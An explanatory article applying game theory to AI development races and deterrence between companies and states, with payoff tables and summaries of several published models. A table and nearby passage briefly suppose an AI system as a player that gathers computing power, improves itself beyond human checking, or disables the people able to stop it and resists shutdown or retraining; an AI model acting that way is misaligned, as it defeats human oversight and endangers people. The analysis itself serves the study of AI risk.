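# Deterrence and racing between AI developers as games of mutual threat

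## The players, their choices and the basic games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on others' choices as well as its own. It became a field in 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and students of war and diplomacy adopted it soon afterwards. Researchers now use it to analyse the competition for powerful artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks, and governments are taking a growing interest. A competitor can speed up, try to stop a rival by sabotage or force, or give way. Its choice will depend on how it ranks the possible results and what it expects the rival to do. Fairly small changes in either can turn a peaceful rivalry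 violent.

### A race in one table

A player may be one person or any group that acts as a unit, such as a company, a government or an alliance. Frank Zagare's *Game Theory*, an introduction for students of security, cites an analysis of the July 1914 crisis with two players, "Russia–France" and "Austria–Germany". A strategy is a plan for what the player will do in every situation that might come up. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values an outcome. Often only the order of the payoffs matters, but their sizes matter too when players have to weigh probabilities.

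Zagare's first example is an arms race, and his payoffs apply equally well to two AI developers, A and B. Each chooses either to develop carefully or to race, which means going as fast as possible and accepting less safety work. Each cell lists A's payoff first, where 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

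If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 4 for racing. Racing is therefore A's best response, meaning the strategy that gives A the highest payoff against that choice by B. If B races, A gets 1 for care and 2 for racing, so racing is again the best response. This makes racing a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other side does. B has the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

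The cell where both race is a Nash equilibrium (named after the mathematician John Nash), meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own choice. If A alone turned careful, it would drop from 2 to 1. The cell where both are careful is not an equilibrium, because either side could move from 3 to 4 by racing.

Rationality here means only that a player acts consistently towards its own goals, even if they are unwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player with a dominant strategy needs to know only its own payoffs, not its rival's. So if the table is right, better information about the other developer's intentions would not lead either developer to slow down.

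### Four rankings, four games

The standard names for a player's two options are "cooperate" and "defect". In a race, cooperating means being careful and defecting means racing; in a military standoff, cooperating means holding fire and defecting means attacking. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes, and the ranking determines the game. The first three rankings below come from political scientist Kenneth Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), and the last comes from Stanford University's *Other Dilemmas*.

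| Game | One player's ranking, best to worst | Equilibria without chance moves |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | I alone defect; both cooperate; both defect; I alone cooperate | Both defect |
| Assurance game (Stag Hunt) | Both cooperate; I alone defect; both defect; I alone cooperate | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | I alone defect; both cooperate; I alone cooperate; both defect | One defects and the other cooperates (either way round) |
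| Deadlock | I alone defect; both defect; both cooperate; I alone cooperate | Both defect |

The game in the two developers' table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The name comes from a story by Albert Tucker in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if they both stayed silent than if they both confessed. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row.

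In the assurance game, players are not tempted to exploit each other's cooperation, but each still fears that the others won't cooperate. The usual example is a group of hunters surrounding a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they all eat well; if one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats lightly and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, but one who doubts the others does better to chase the rabbit. Two AI developers in this position would each be content to proceed carefully if confident that the other would too. A promise backed by inspection might give them enough confidence, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma each would break the promise if it could.

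In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but nothing in the game determines which driver should swerve. Players can also use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each move. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict involving advanced AI, gives Chicken these payoffs: 0 each if both swerve, 1 for the driver who goes straight while the other swerves, −1 for the one who swerves alone, and −10 each for a crash. If the other driver swerves with probability *p*, the average payoff is −(1 − *p*) for swerving and *p* − 10(1 − *p*) for going straight. The two are equal at *p* = 0.9. If both drivers swerve with that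 probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, so sensible play by both still carries a 1% risk of a crash, the outcome they both rank last.

Deadlock resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma in that defecting is dominant, but in Deadlock both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so neither would gain from an agreement to cooperate. Two states are in Deadlock if each would rather have an arms race than arms control, and neither trust nor inspection will lead them to an agreement.

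Observers can easily pick the wrong game. Harrison Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually poor models of conflict between states. Oye draws a rule of thumb from this warning, which is that an observer of a conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a bargain. AI risks are just as hard to classify. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, used a language model to match 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks to six simple games. The model classified 604 of them as involving several parties choosing strategically, and each of those fitted about three games on average. The model was told to match inclusively, which inflates the overlap. Still, a short description of an AI rivalry rarely settles which game it is, so one needs to know the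 payoffs.

Payoffs can also change. If new evidence of danger lowers the value of racing alone in the developers' table from 4 to 2.5, careful development by both, still worth 3, becomes each side's best outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma has then become an assurance game, or Stag Hunt. Oye credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with the general point that this can happen when the gains from cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploiting the other side.

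### Race, attack and concede

Three moves recur in models of AI rivalry, though they look different for different players.

| | Race | Attack | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Move staff and computing power from safety work to capability; release sooner | Sabotage or break into a rival's systems (a crime) | Stop a project or settle for second place |
| **State** | Fund and hurry its developers; relax safety rules | Cyberattack, covert sabotage or a military strike on data centres | Halt or limit its programme, or accept a rival's lead |
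| **AI system** | Gather computing power, or improve itself faster than people can check | Disable a rival system, or the people and machines able to stop it | Accept shutdown, retraining or a lesser role |

Models that include attack as a move are mostly about states or AI systems. A company that damaged a competitor's data centre would face prosecution, and most models of commercial rivalry leave attack out because of the expected penalty. Companies can sue, lobby and hire away a rival's engineers, but these are ways of competing harder and count as racing. States have no higher court that can enforce its judgments, so attack remains an option for them. An AI system that pursued its own goals might not regard the law as binding either.

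In practice, companies and states are harder to separate, since a government can push its companies to hurry or order them to stop. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) deal with this by making two countries the players, assuming that each guides its developers, and leaving out the tactics of individual firms.

AI systems can enter a game in two ways. A person may delegate a decision to one, as Cobben and colleagues do when they have a language model play a defence minister who must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly. The system may also be a player itself, with interests that differ from its developer's. The second case is still largely a modelling assumption, but the payoff tables work the same way.

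The game depends on which moves are available to the players. If they can't attack, the game is a pure race, in which a player can hurt its rival only by finishing first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, for example, each country chooses only between a baseline and an accelerated pace. If the analyst instead treats the state of the race as given, each side decides whether to attack now or hold.

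*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons to show that the same rivals with the same weapons can face different games, depending on which decision is modelled. The first decision is whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1, and a state that alone has a weapon can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder therefore gains 1 and its rival loses 2; if both build, each loses 1; if neither builds, each gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second decision is whether to fire when both states have weapons that can survive a first blow and be used to retaliate, which strategists call a second strike. If neither fires, each gets 0. If only one fires, it suffers retaliation and gets −2, while the other gets −5 because the incoming strike destroys part of its arsenal. If both fire, each gets −4. Each state therefore wants to hold if the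 other holds and to fire if the other fires, which makes this an assurance game.

When one side makes a demand or a threat, the other must decide whether to concede. If both would rather concede than fight, they are playing some version of Chicken, and each has a reason to look more stubborn than it is. Some proposals combine threats with concession. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any rival project aimed at AI dominance, hoping that the prospect of attack would make everyone concede the race in advance.

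### Deterrence and credible threats

Deterring someone means keeping them from acting by threatening a response that would leave them worse off. The modern theory owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) treated enemies as sharing some interests, above all in avoiding a war neither wanted. Zagare thinks calling Schelling the inventor of deterrence theory is a stretch, but still starts with him.

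Threats are easy to make, but difficulty arises if the other side ignores them. Zagare illustrates this with a small game borrowed from the economist John Harsanyi, which applies readily to AI. State A can leave things as they are or race for dominance. State B has threatened to attack if A races. If A doesn't race, A gets 1 and B gets 3. If A races and B concedes, each gets 2. If A races and B attacks, each gets 0.

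If A believed the threat, it would hold back, since it would get 1 instead of 0. But once A has started to race, B gets 0 from attacking and 2 from conceding, so B concedes. A can foresee this, so it races. Solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction. The game also has an equilibrium in which A holds back for fear of the attack. This meets the definition given earlier, because B never has to carry out its threat and so loses nothing by making it, but the threat is a bluff. In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, which keeps only the equilibria in which every player would still want to follow its plan at each point the game could reach. A threat that passes this test is credible, meaning that its maker would have reason to carry it out if defied.

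If B's payoff from attacking rises to 2.5, the result reverses. B would now attack if A raced, so A holds back, because holding back gives it 1 and being attacked gives it 0. If A's payoff from that fight also rises to 1.5, A races even though it expects the attack. Deterrence in this game therefore requires both a credible threat and a challenger that prefers the status quo to the fight.

Zagare uses this simple game to criticize classical deterrence theory. If war is the worst outcome for everyone, as Schelling and others supposed of nuclear war, a rational defender will always give in, so deterrence should fail. The criticism holds for a single exchange between players who know each other's payoffs. Much of the later work on deterrence covers cases where those conditions do not hold, such as when the challenger cannot be sure that the defender would back down.

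### The prize and the danger

Many writers on AI expect the winner of the race to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all rivals. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2024 passage quoted in the LessWrong essay, argued that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, which would make any arms-control agreement very unstable. Hunter Ash, also quoted there, adds that the loser could not retaliate, because once a rival has a working superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), it is too late to start building one. If that is right, deterrence has to work before the race is over.

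A prize of this kind would also remove one of the usual reasons for rivals to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma at least, rivals who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate now, because cheating would lose them cooperation later. As Oye explains, that requires the payoffs to stay roughly the same from one round to the next, and a successful surprise attack would change them permanently. A decisive lead in AI would do the same, which is a reason to study games played only once.

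No one has yet held such an advantage, and its size is conjecture. Abraham and colleagues allow that a country in second place might even do better than the leader by learning from the leader's work.

The danger, unlike the prize, may fall on everyone. Developers could lose control of a system whose goals differ from theirs, and the harm would not stop at the border of the country that built it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer the same harm if either accelerates. Some leaders of AI companies share the worry. According to the LessWrong essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If a developer faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it wins carelessly or loses to a careless rival, racing alone becomes less attractive. The size of the risk and of the prize determines how much less attractive,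 and therefore whether two developers who cannot attack each other face a Prisoner's Dilemma or an assurance game.

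## Racing when nobody can attack

Developers that can't attack each other can still harm each other by finishing first or by causing an accident that affects everyone. Each has to decide how much safety work to give up for speed. Models of this choice differ mainly in how bad the accident is and in whether a developer can make it less likely by slowing down.

### Paying for speed with safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest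 score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it nearly always can.

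In the simplest version no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the real state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose that a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* equal teams it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε for nothing. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

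*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race is as likely to end in disaster as in success. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2. With two teams and half the enmity, it is 1, and there is no risk of disaster.

### What rivals know about each other

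Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
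| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams have no information about capability. When they know everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader might choose a safety level of 0.6. The second team could then overtake it only by dropping its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win also gives it 0.3 (half of 0.6), so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, *e*, so a leader with a narrow lead takes large risks.

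When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones mostly don't. A disaster is then likely only if the winner is weak, which means every team is weak. More competitors usually mean more danger, but here they can reduce it by making it less likely that every team is weak. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that AI developers should hide their progress. In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that certainty with a probability. For two states, the chance that the first one wins is

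1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, the lead is the difference between their scores, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 10 and almost always at *m* = 100. Armstrong's race is the extreme case, in which *m* is infinite.

More decisive races were more dangerous under most settings, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of victory by more. Publishing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, a race is safer when everyone's capability is public than when each state knows only its own.

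The Manhattan Project illustrates how secrecy between rivals can lead them to take greater risks. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

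The effect of the gap between rivals also depends on how much they dislike each other. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and his co-authors summarise the results as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Nobody has measured decisiveness or enmity for AI development, so these models can't settle whether openness about progress would help today. They do suggest that the more decisive a lead of a few months would be, the weaker the case for openness.

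In Armstrong's model, a team at full enmity considers a disaster no worse than losing the race. This limits what the model can show about catastrophe, because a developer that expected a disaster to kill everyone, including its own staff, would presumably consider it worse than losing.

### A prize, a head start and a shared cost

Abraham and colleagues set no upper limit on the harm from a disaster. In their model, two countries choose simultaneously between baseline development and acceleration, which shifts resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse and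 conflict between great powers.

Suppose that the rival is careful. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the price is *c*. If the rival is already accelerating, the country will suffer *c* whatever it does. Accelerating too then gains it the same amount at no extra cost, so it always pays. The type of game therefore depends on a single comparison:

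- If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If it is less than *c*, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and her co-authors call a coordination game.

Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. One country's payoffs are as follows, for a low and a high cost of disaster:

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 |
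|---|---|---|
| Accelerate while the rival is careful | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both careful | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |
| Careful while the rival accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |

At *c* = 1 each country can raise its payoff from 6 to 7.4 by cutting corners while the other is careful, so both being careful is not an equilibrium. At *c* = 4 it is an equilibrium, because neither country wants to switch to cutting corners. A policy could move the countries from the first column to the second by raising their estimate of the danger, narrowing the gap between first and second place, or reducing the head start that cutting corners gives.

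Both countries accelerating remains an equilibrium even at *c* = 4, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 2 by accelerating and −0.4 by being careful. This is why Abraham and her colleagues stress verification, meaning ways for each country to check on the other. They also assume that both countries agree about the danger. If one believes that *c* is 4 but knows that the other believes it is 1, it expects the other to accelerate and does best to accelerate too, so convincing only one government of the danger would not slow this race.

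### A race with many rounds

Fear of losing later cooperation can keep rivals careful, but the arrival of AGI would end the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore model AGI's arrival as random. In each round, AGI has a probability *p* of not arriving. If it doesn't arrive, the countries collect a smaller return from the AI they have and play again.

Suppose the return in such a round is 1 each if both countries are careful and 0.5 each if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.5. Suppose also that the other numbers are those in the column where *c* = 1, which makes a single round a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each country had to choose its pace at the start and could never change it, each would accelerate, because accelerating leaves it better off both before AGI arrives and when it does.

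If the countries can respond to each other, they can use a strategy known as grim trigger, in which both start out careful, but if either ever accelerates, both accelerate from then on. A country that accelerates first gets a better chance of winning that round and a better return if AGI doesn't arrive, but loses the higher returns of joint care in every later round. With these numbers, care is stable as long as *p* is above about 0.55. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, neither country accelerates. If it has an 80% chance, both do, because there will probably be no later round in which to be punished.

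Restraint is thus easiest to maintain while AGI seems distant, which is also when it does the least good. Abraham and her co-authors hold *p* constant and leave a changing *p* to future work. If both countries saw AGI approaching, they might abandon restraint some time before it arrived, since each would expect the other to cheat near the end. The punishment also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

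### How likely does disaster have to be?

In the RAND model, somebody builds AGI even if both countries are careful. Some proposals ask instead that nobody build it until it is safe. To see when such a pause could hold, suppose each country gets 0 if both pause. A country that builds AGI successfully gains 10 and its rival loses 10, but each loses 90 in a disaster. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters.

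| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Race while the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pause while the rival races | −14 | −26 |

The first column is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the second is an assurance game. The game changes from one to the other when racing alone is worth exactly as much as the pause. If the prize is worth *W* and the disaster is a loss of *D*, this happens when the probability of disaster is *W*/(*W* + *D*), which here is 10/100, or 10%. The threshold would be 1% for someone who thought disaster 99 times as bad as victory is good, and 50% for someone who thought the two equally large.

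The loser's payoff doesn't appear in the formula. A country whose rival has paused is in no danger of losing, so fear of defeat gives it no reason to break the pause. That fear does matter if the country is unsure whether its rival has really paused. Pointing to the horror of defeat therefore shows why a pause needs inspection, but not that each side would cheat on a pause it could verify.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman defended a similar view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They called the race for superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, arguing that racing increases the risks of both great-power war and loss of control. This summary of their argument comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on the exact point at which a moratorium would serve a state's own interest.

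In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state, the frontrunner, may have a lead over the other, the laggard. Each state either pauses or races. If the winner paused, its system is safe; if it raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, can be any multiple of the value of a safe win.

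In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal states, with fairly little luck involved, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. According to the paper's formulas, it should still pause if the rival pauses and *C* is above about 1.6. If *C* is above about 8.9, it should pause even if the rival races. Below 1.6 both states race, and between the two thresholds they are in an assurance game. More luck lowers both thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 when the paper's measure of uncertainty doubles, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less. This agrees with what Emery-Xu et al. found about decisiveness.

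A fourth pattern, called subversion in the paper, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and *C* is 2. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing, and does so. The frontrunner does better to pause, because it has a good chance of winning anyway. In this case, it would take a bigger catastrophe to restrain the laggard than the frontrunner.

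The model's "moratorium" is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban, because two states that pause still finish the race, and one of them wins a perfectly safe superintelligence. Pausing is therefore more attractive in the model than a real halt would be, which helps keep the thresholds low. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that racing carries a 15% risk. If the risk were 5%, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, *C* would have to reach about 2.9 before two equal states could rely on a mutual pause.

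Roussel and his co-authors argue that states are coming to see the danger as larger. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, polls of Americans, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This shows rising concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against supremacy, the ratio that decides the game.

### Tan's suicide region

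Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that evidence of greater danger need not slow the race, even if a sufficiently bad disaster would make restraint rational. His two players are near the end of the race, and each is deciding whether to deploy its AGI before the other does.

Deploying costs *I*. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with human welfare, and it produces a value of *V*. The leader keeps most of this and the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

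Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player wants to lead if the first line is greater than the second. The term (1 − π)*D* is in both lines, so it cancels. What remains is a threshold for the value of AGI, above which each player would rather deploy than let the other do so:

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

The size of the disaster does not affect whether a player deploys. Suppose *I* = 1, π = 0.5 and *S* = 0, so that each player deploys once *V* passes 2. If *V* is 6 and a disaster lowers each player's payoff by 10, the leader expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3 and the follower expects −5. If a disaster lowers each payoff by 100, the leader expects −48 and the follower −50. Leading is better by 2 in both cases, although it is also worse than if AGI had never existed.

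For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, *V* would have to pass 12 when *D* is 10, or 102 when *D* is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows with *D*, because the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile rises while the value at which the players deploy stays at 2. (The paper contains slips in the algebra for the region's width and for the condition under which it exists, but the two threshold formulas are correct and the conclusion follows from them.)

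Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that decides against a first strike keeps the peace, so its payoff from waiting is 0, with no disaster term to cancel the one in its payoff from striking. With the same numbers, where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, a state would strike only for a prize above 12 when *D* is 10 and above 102 when *D* is 100, so worse weapons deter more strongly. In Tan's AGI race, the player who waits suffers the same disaster as the player who acts. A shorter version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes mutual destruction in this race as a baseline condition and no longer a deterrent.

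Fear can even speed up the race. Suppose each player thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. With *D* at 100, leading seems to each to save 10 in expected harm, which is more than the cost of deploying. Each would then deploy at any value of *V*, believing it was protecting the world from the other.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make the deploying player post a sum that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. This penalty lowers the leader's payoff but not the follower's. To match what would be best for both players together, it has to be 2*D*, twice the loss from global ruin, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much. A smaller sum would still raise the threshold. The second remedy is to share the prize, but in the example with *D* = 10 the follower would have to receive about 45% of it.

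### Does waiting help?

The cancellation depends on what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys a system just as dangerous. Replace that certainty with a probability *r*, and suppose that if the rival also waits, both get 0. With *S* = 0, the threshold becomes:

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − π)*D*) / π

This gives Tan's result when *r* is 1 and the nuclear result when *r* is 0. With *D* at 100, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, as before. It rises to 12 if the rival has a 10% chance of holding back, and to 52 if that chance is 50%. The size of the disaster matters again if there is any chance that waiting will avoid it, and the worse the disaster, the smaller that chance needs to be.

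This also explains how Tan and the RAND researchers can reach different conclusions. In the RAND model, too, the harm from a disaster doesn't affect a country's choice when its rival is accelerating. It matters only when the rival is careful, a case Tan sets aside because he considers the race already under way. Tan's game doesn't cover a country that can still influence its rival's choice, or one that can see its rival is years from finishing. He accepts that the leader could put safety first if reliable monitoring showed the rival to be far behind. But he worries that a laggard might rush out an unsafe system if it saw the leader about to finish.

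Waiting might also help if two hurried projects are more dangerous than one. Armstrong, Tan and Roussel count only the danger from the first system deployed. Emery-Xu and his co-authors relaxed this assumption and found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters. Abraham and her co-authors list the added danger from a second hurried project among the changes that would alter their game. In the RAND example with *c* = 4, if the cost rises to 7 when both countries accelerate, a country facing an accelerating rival gets −0.4 by being careful and −1 by accelerating too. Being careful is now its best choice whatever the rival does. If acceleration by one country costs only 1 but acceleration by both still costs 7, each wants to accelerate only if the other doesn't, and the game is Chicken.

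Tan's other strong assumption is that the second mover gets almost nothing. His threshold is 2 when the follower gets no share and 4 when it gets a quarter, so a modest share changes little. The threshold rises to 20 when the follower gets 45%, and if the prize is evenly split, no value of *V* is high enough to make a player want to go first. When *S* = 0, a follower whose rival succeeds gets 0, even though Tan describes the loser of the race as forfeiting its sovereignty. Subtracting something for lost sovereignty would lower the threshold below 2.

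Researchers disagree about how much a second-placed country would get. Roussel and his colleagues cite work by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum that challenges the idea that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. But Tan's argument depends more on the assumption about waiting than on the one about the loser's share. A larger share for the loser delays deployment without making the disaster a factor in the decision, while even a small chance of mutual restraint makes it one.

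### Conditional restraint in 2026

In 2026, two leading developers acted like players who would slow down only on certain conditions. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A revised policy took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

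In Armstrong's model, a leader can take safety precautions in proportion to its lead without falling behind. In the moratorium paper's example, a state that is level with a racing rival should pause only if catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as victory is good. For a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning, the threshold is about 1.4 times. But if every developer adopts this rule and several are close together, none of them pauses.

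On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call to pace development and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

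Outside evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they could give each company a reason to believe that the other is being careful, which companies in an assurance game need before they will slow down. The pledges don't show whether the companies are in such a game, because a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also welcome a slower rival and would lose little by admitting evaluators and calling for coordination. The difference would become visible only if the evaluators confirmed that one company had slowed down, since its rival would then slow down too in an assurance game but take the lead in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

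## Mutual destruction games: when each side can attack the other

Once rivals can destroy or disable each other, they have to decide whether to strike as well as how fast to build. In a mutual destruction game, each side either waits or attacks, and both much prefer peace to war. Waiting can preserve the peace in this game, but not in Tan's race to deploy. Peace may still fail because each side has to guess what the other will do.

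### How much fear starts a war

The following game is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Two states, A and B, have weapons that can cripple each other. If both hold, each gets 10. A state that attacks while its rival holds gets *t*, and the rival gets −20. If both attack, each gets *t* − 11. Let *t* be 6:

| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | −20, 6 |
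| **A attacks** | 6, −20 | −5, −5 |

A loses 30 points from B's attack if A holds, but only 11 if A also attacks, because A's attack destroys some of the weapons B would have used.

This is an assurance game. Neither state wants to attack a rival that holds, since 10 is better than 6, but each wants to attack a rival that attacks, since −5 is better than −20. Suppose A thinks that B will attack with probability *p*. A's average payoffs are:

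Holding: 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

Attacking: *t*(1 − *p*) + (*t* − 11)*p* = *t* − 11*p*

Holding is better as long as

*p* < (10 − *t*) / 19

With *t* at 6, the limit is 4/19, or about 0.21. A state with nothing to gain from war will therefore start one if it thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is about to.

The limit depends on how much a state loses from each of two possible mistakes. If it attacks a rival that would have held, it loses 10 − *t*, which is 4 here. If it holds against a rival that attacks, it loses *t* + 9, which is 15. Strategists call this second loss the first-strike advantage, meaning what a state gains by attacking instead of waiting if there is going to be a war. The limit is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, so a state is more willing to attack when an unnecessary war is less harmful or when waiting is more dangerous.

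### Second strike

If both states have a second strike, and retaliation lowers an attacker's payoff by 9, *t* falls from 6 to −3. An unnecessary attack then lowers the attacker's payoff by 13 instead of 4, and the first-strike advantage shrinks from 15 to 6. The limit rises to 13/19, or 0.68, so each state could think its rival more likely than not to attack and still hold.

Retaliation may not be certain, because the victim of an attack may have little to gain from hitting back, the credibility problem Zagare raised. If the attacker expects retaliation with a probability of only 50%, its average loss from retaliation is 4.5, *t* is 1.5 and the limit is 0.45. A missile shield that stopped half the retaliation would have the same effect, so a purely defensive system can make its owner more willing to attack.

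Protecting people and industry against a first strike also helps. If a state that holds while its rival attacks gets −10 instead of −20, the limit at *t* = 6 rises from 0.21 to 0.44, even without retaliation.

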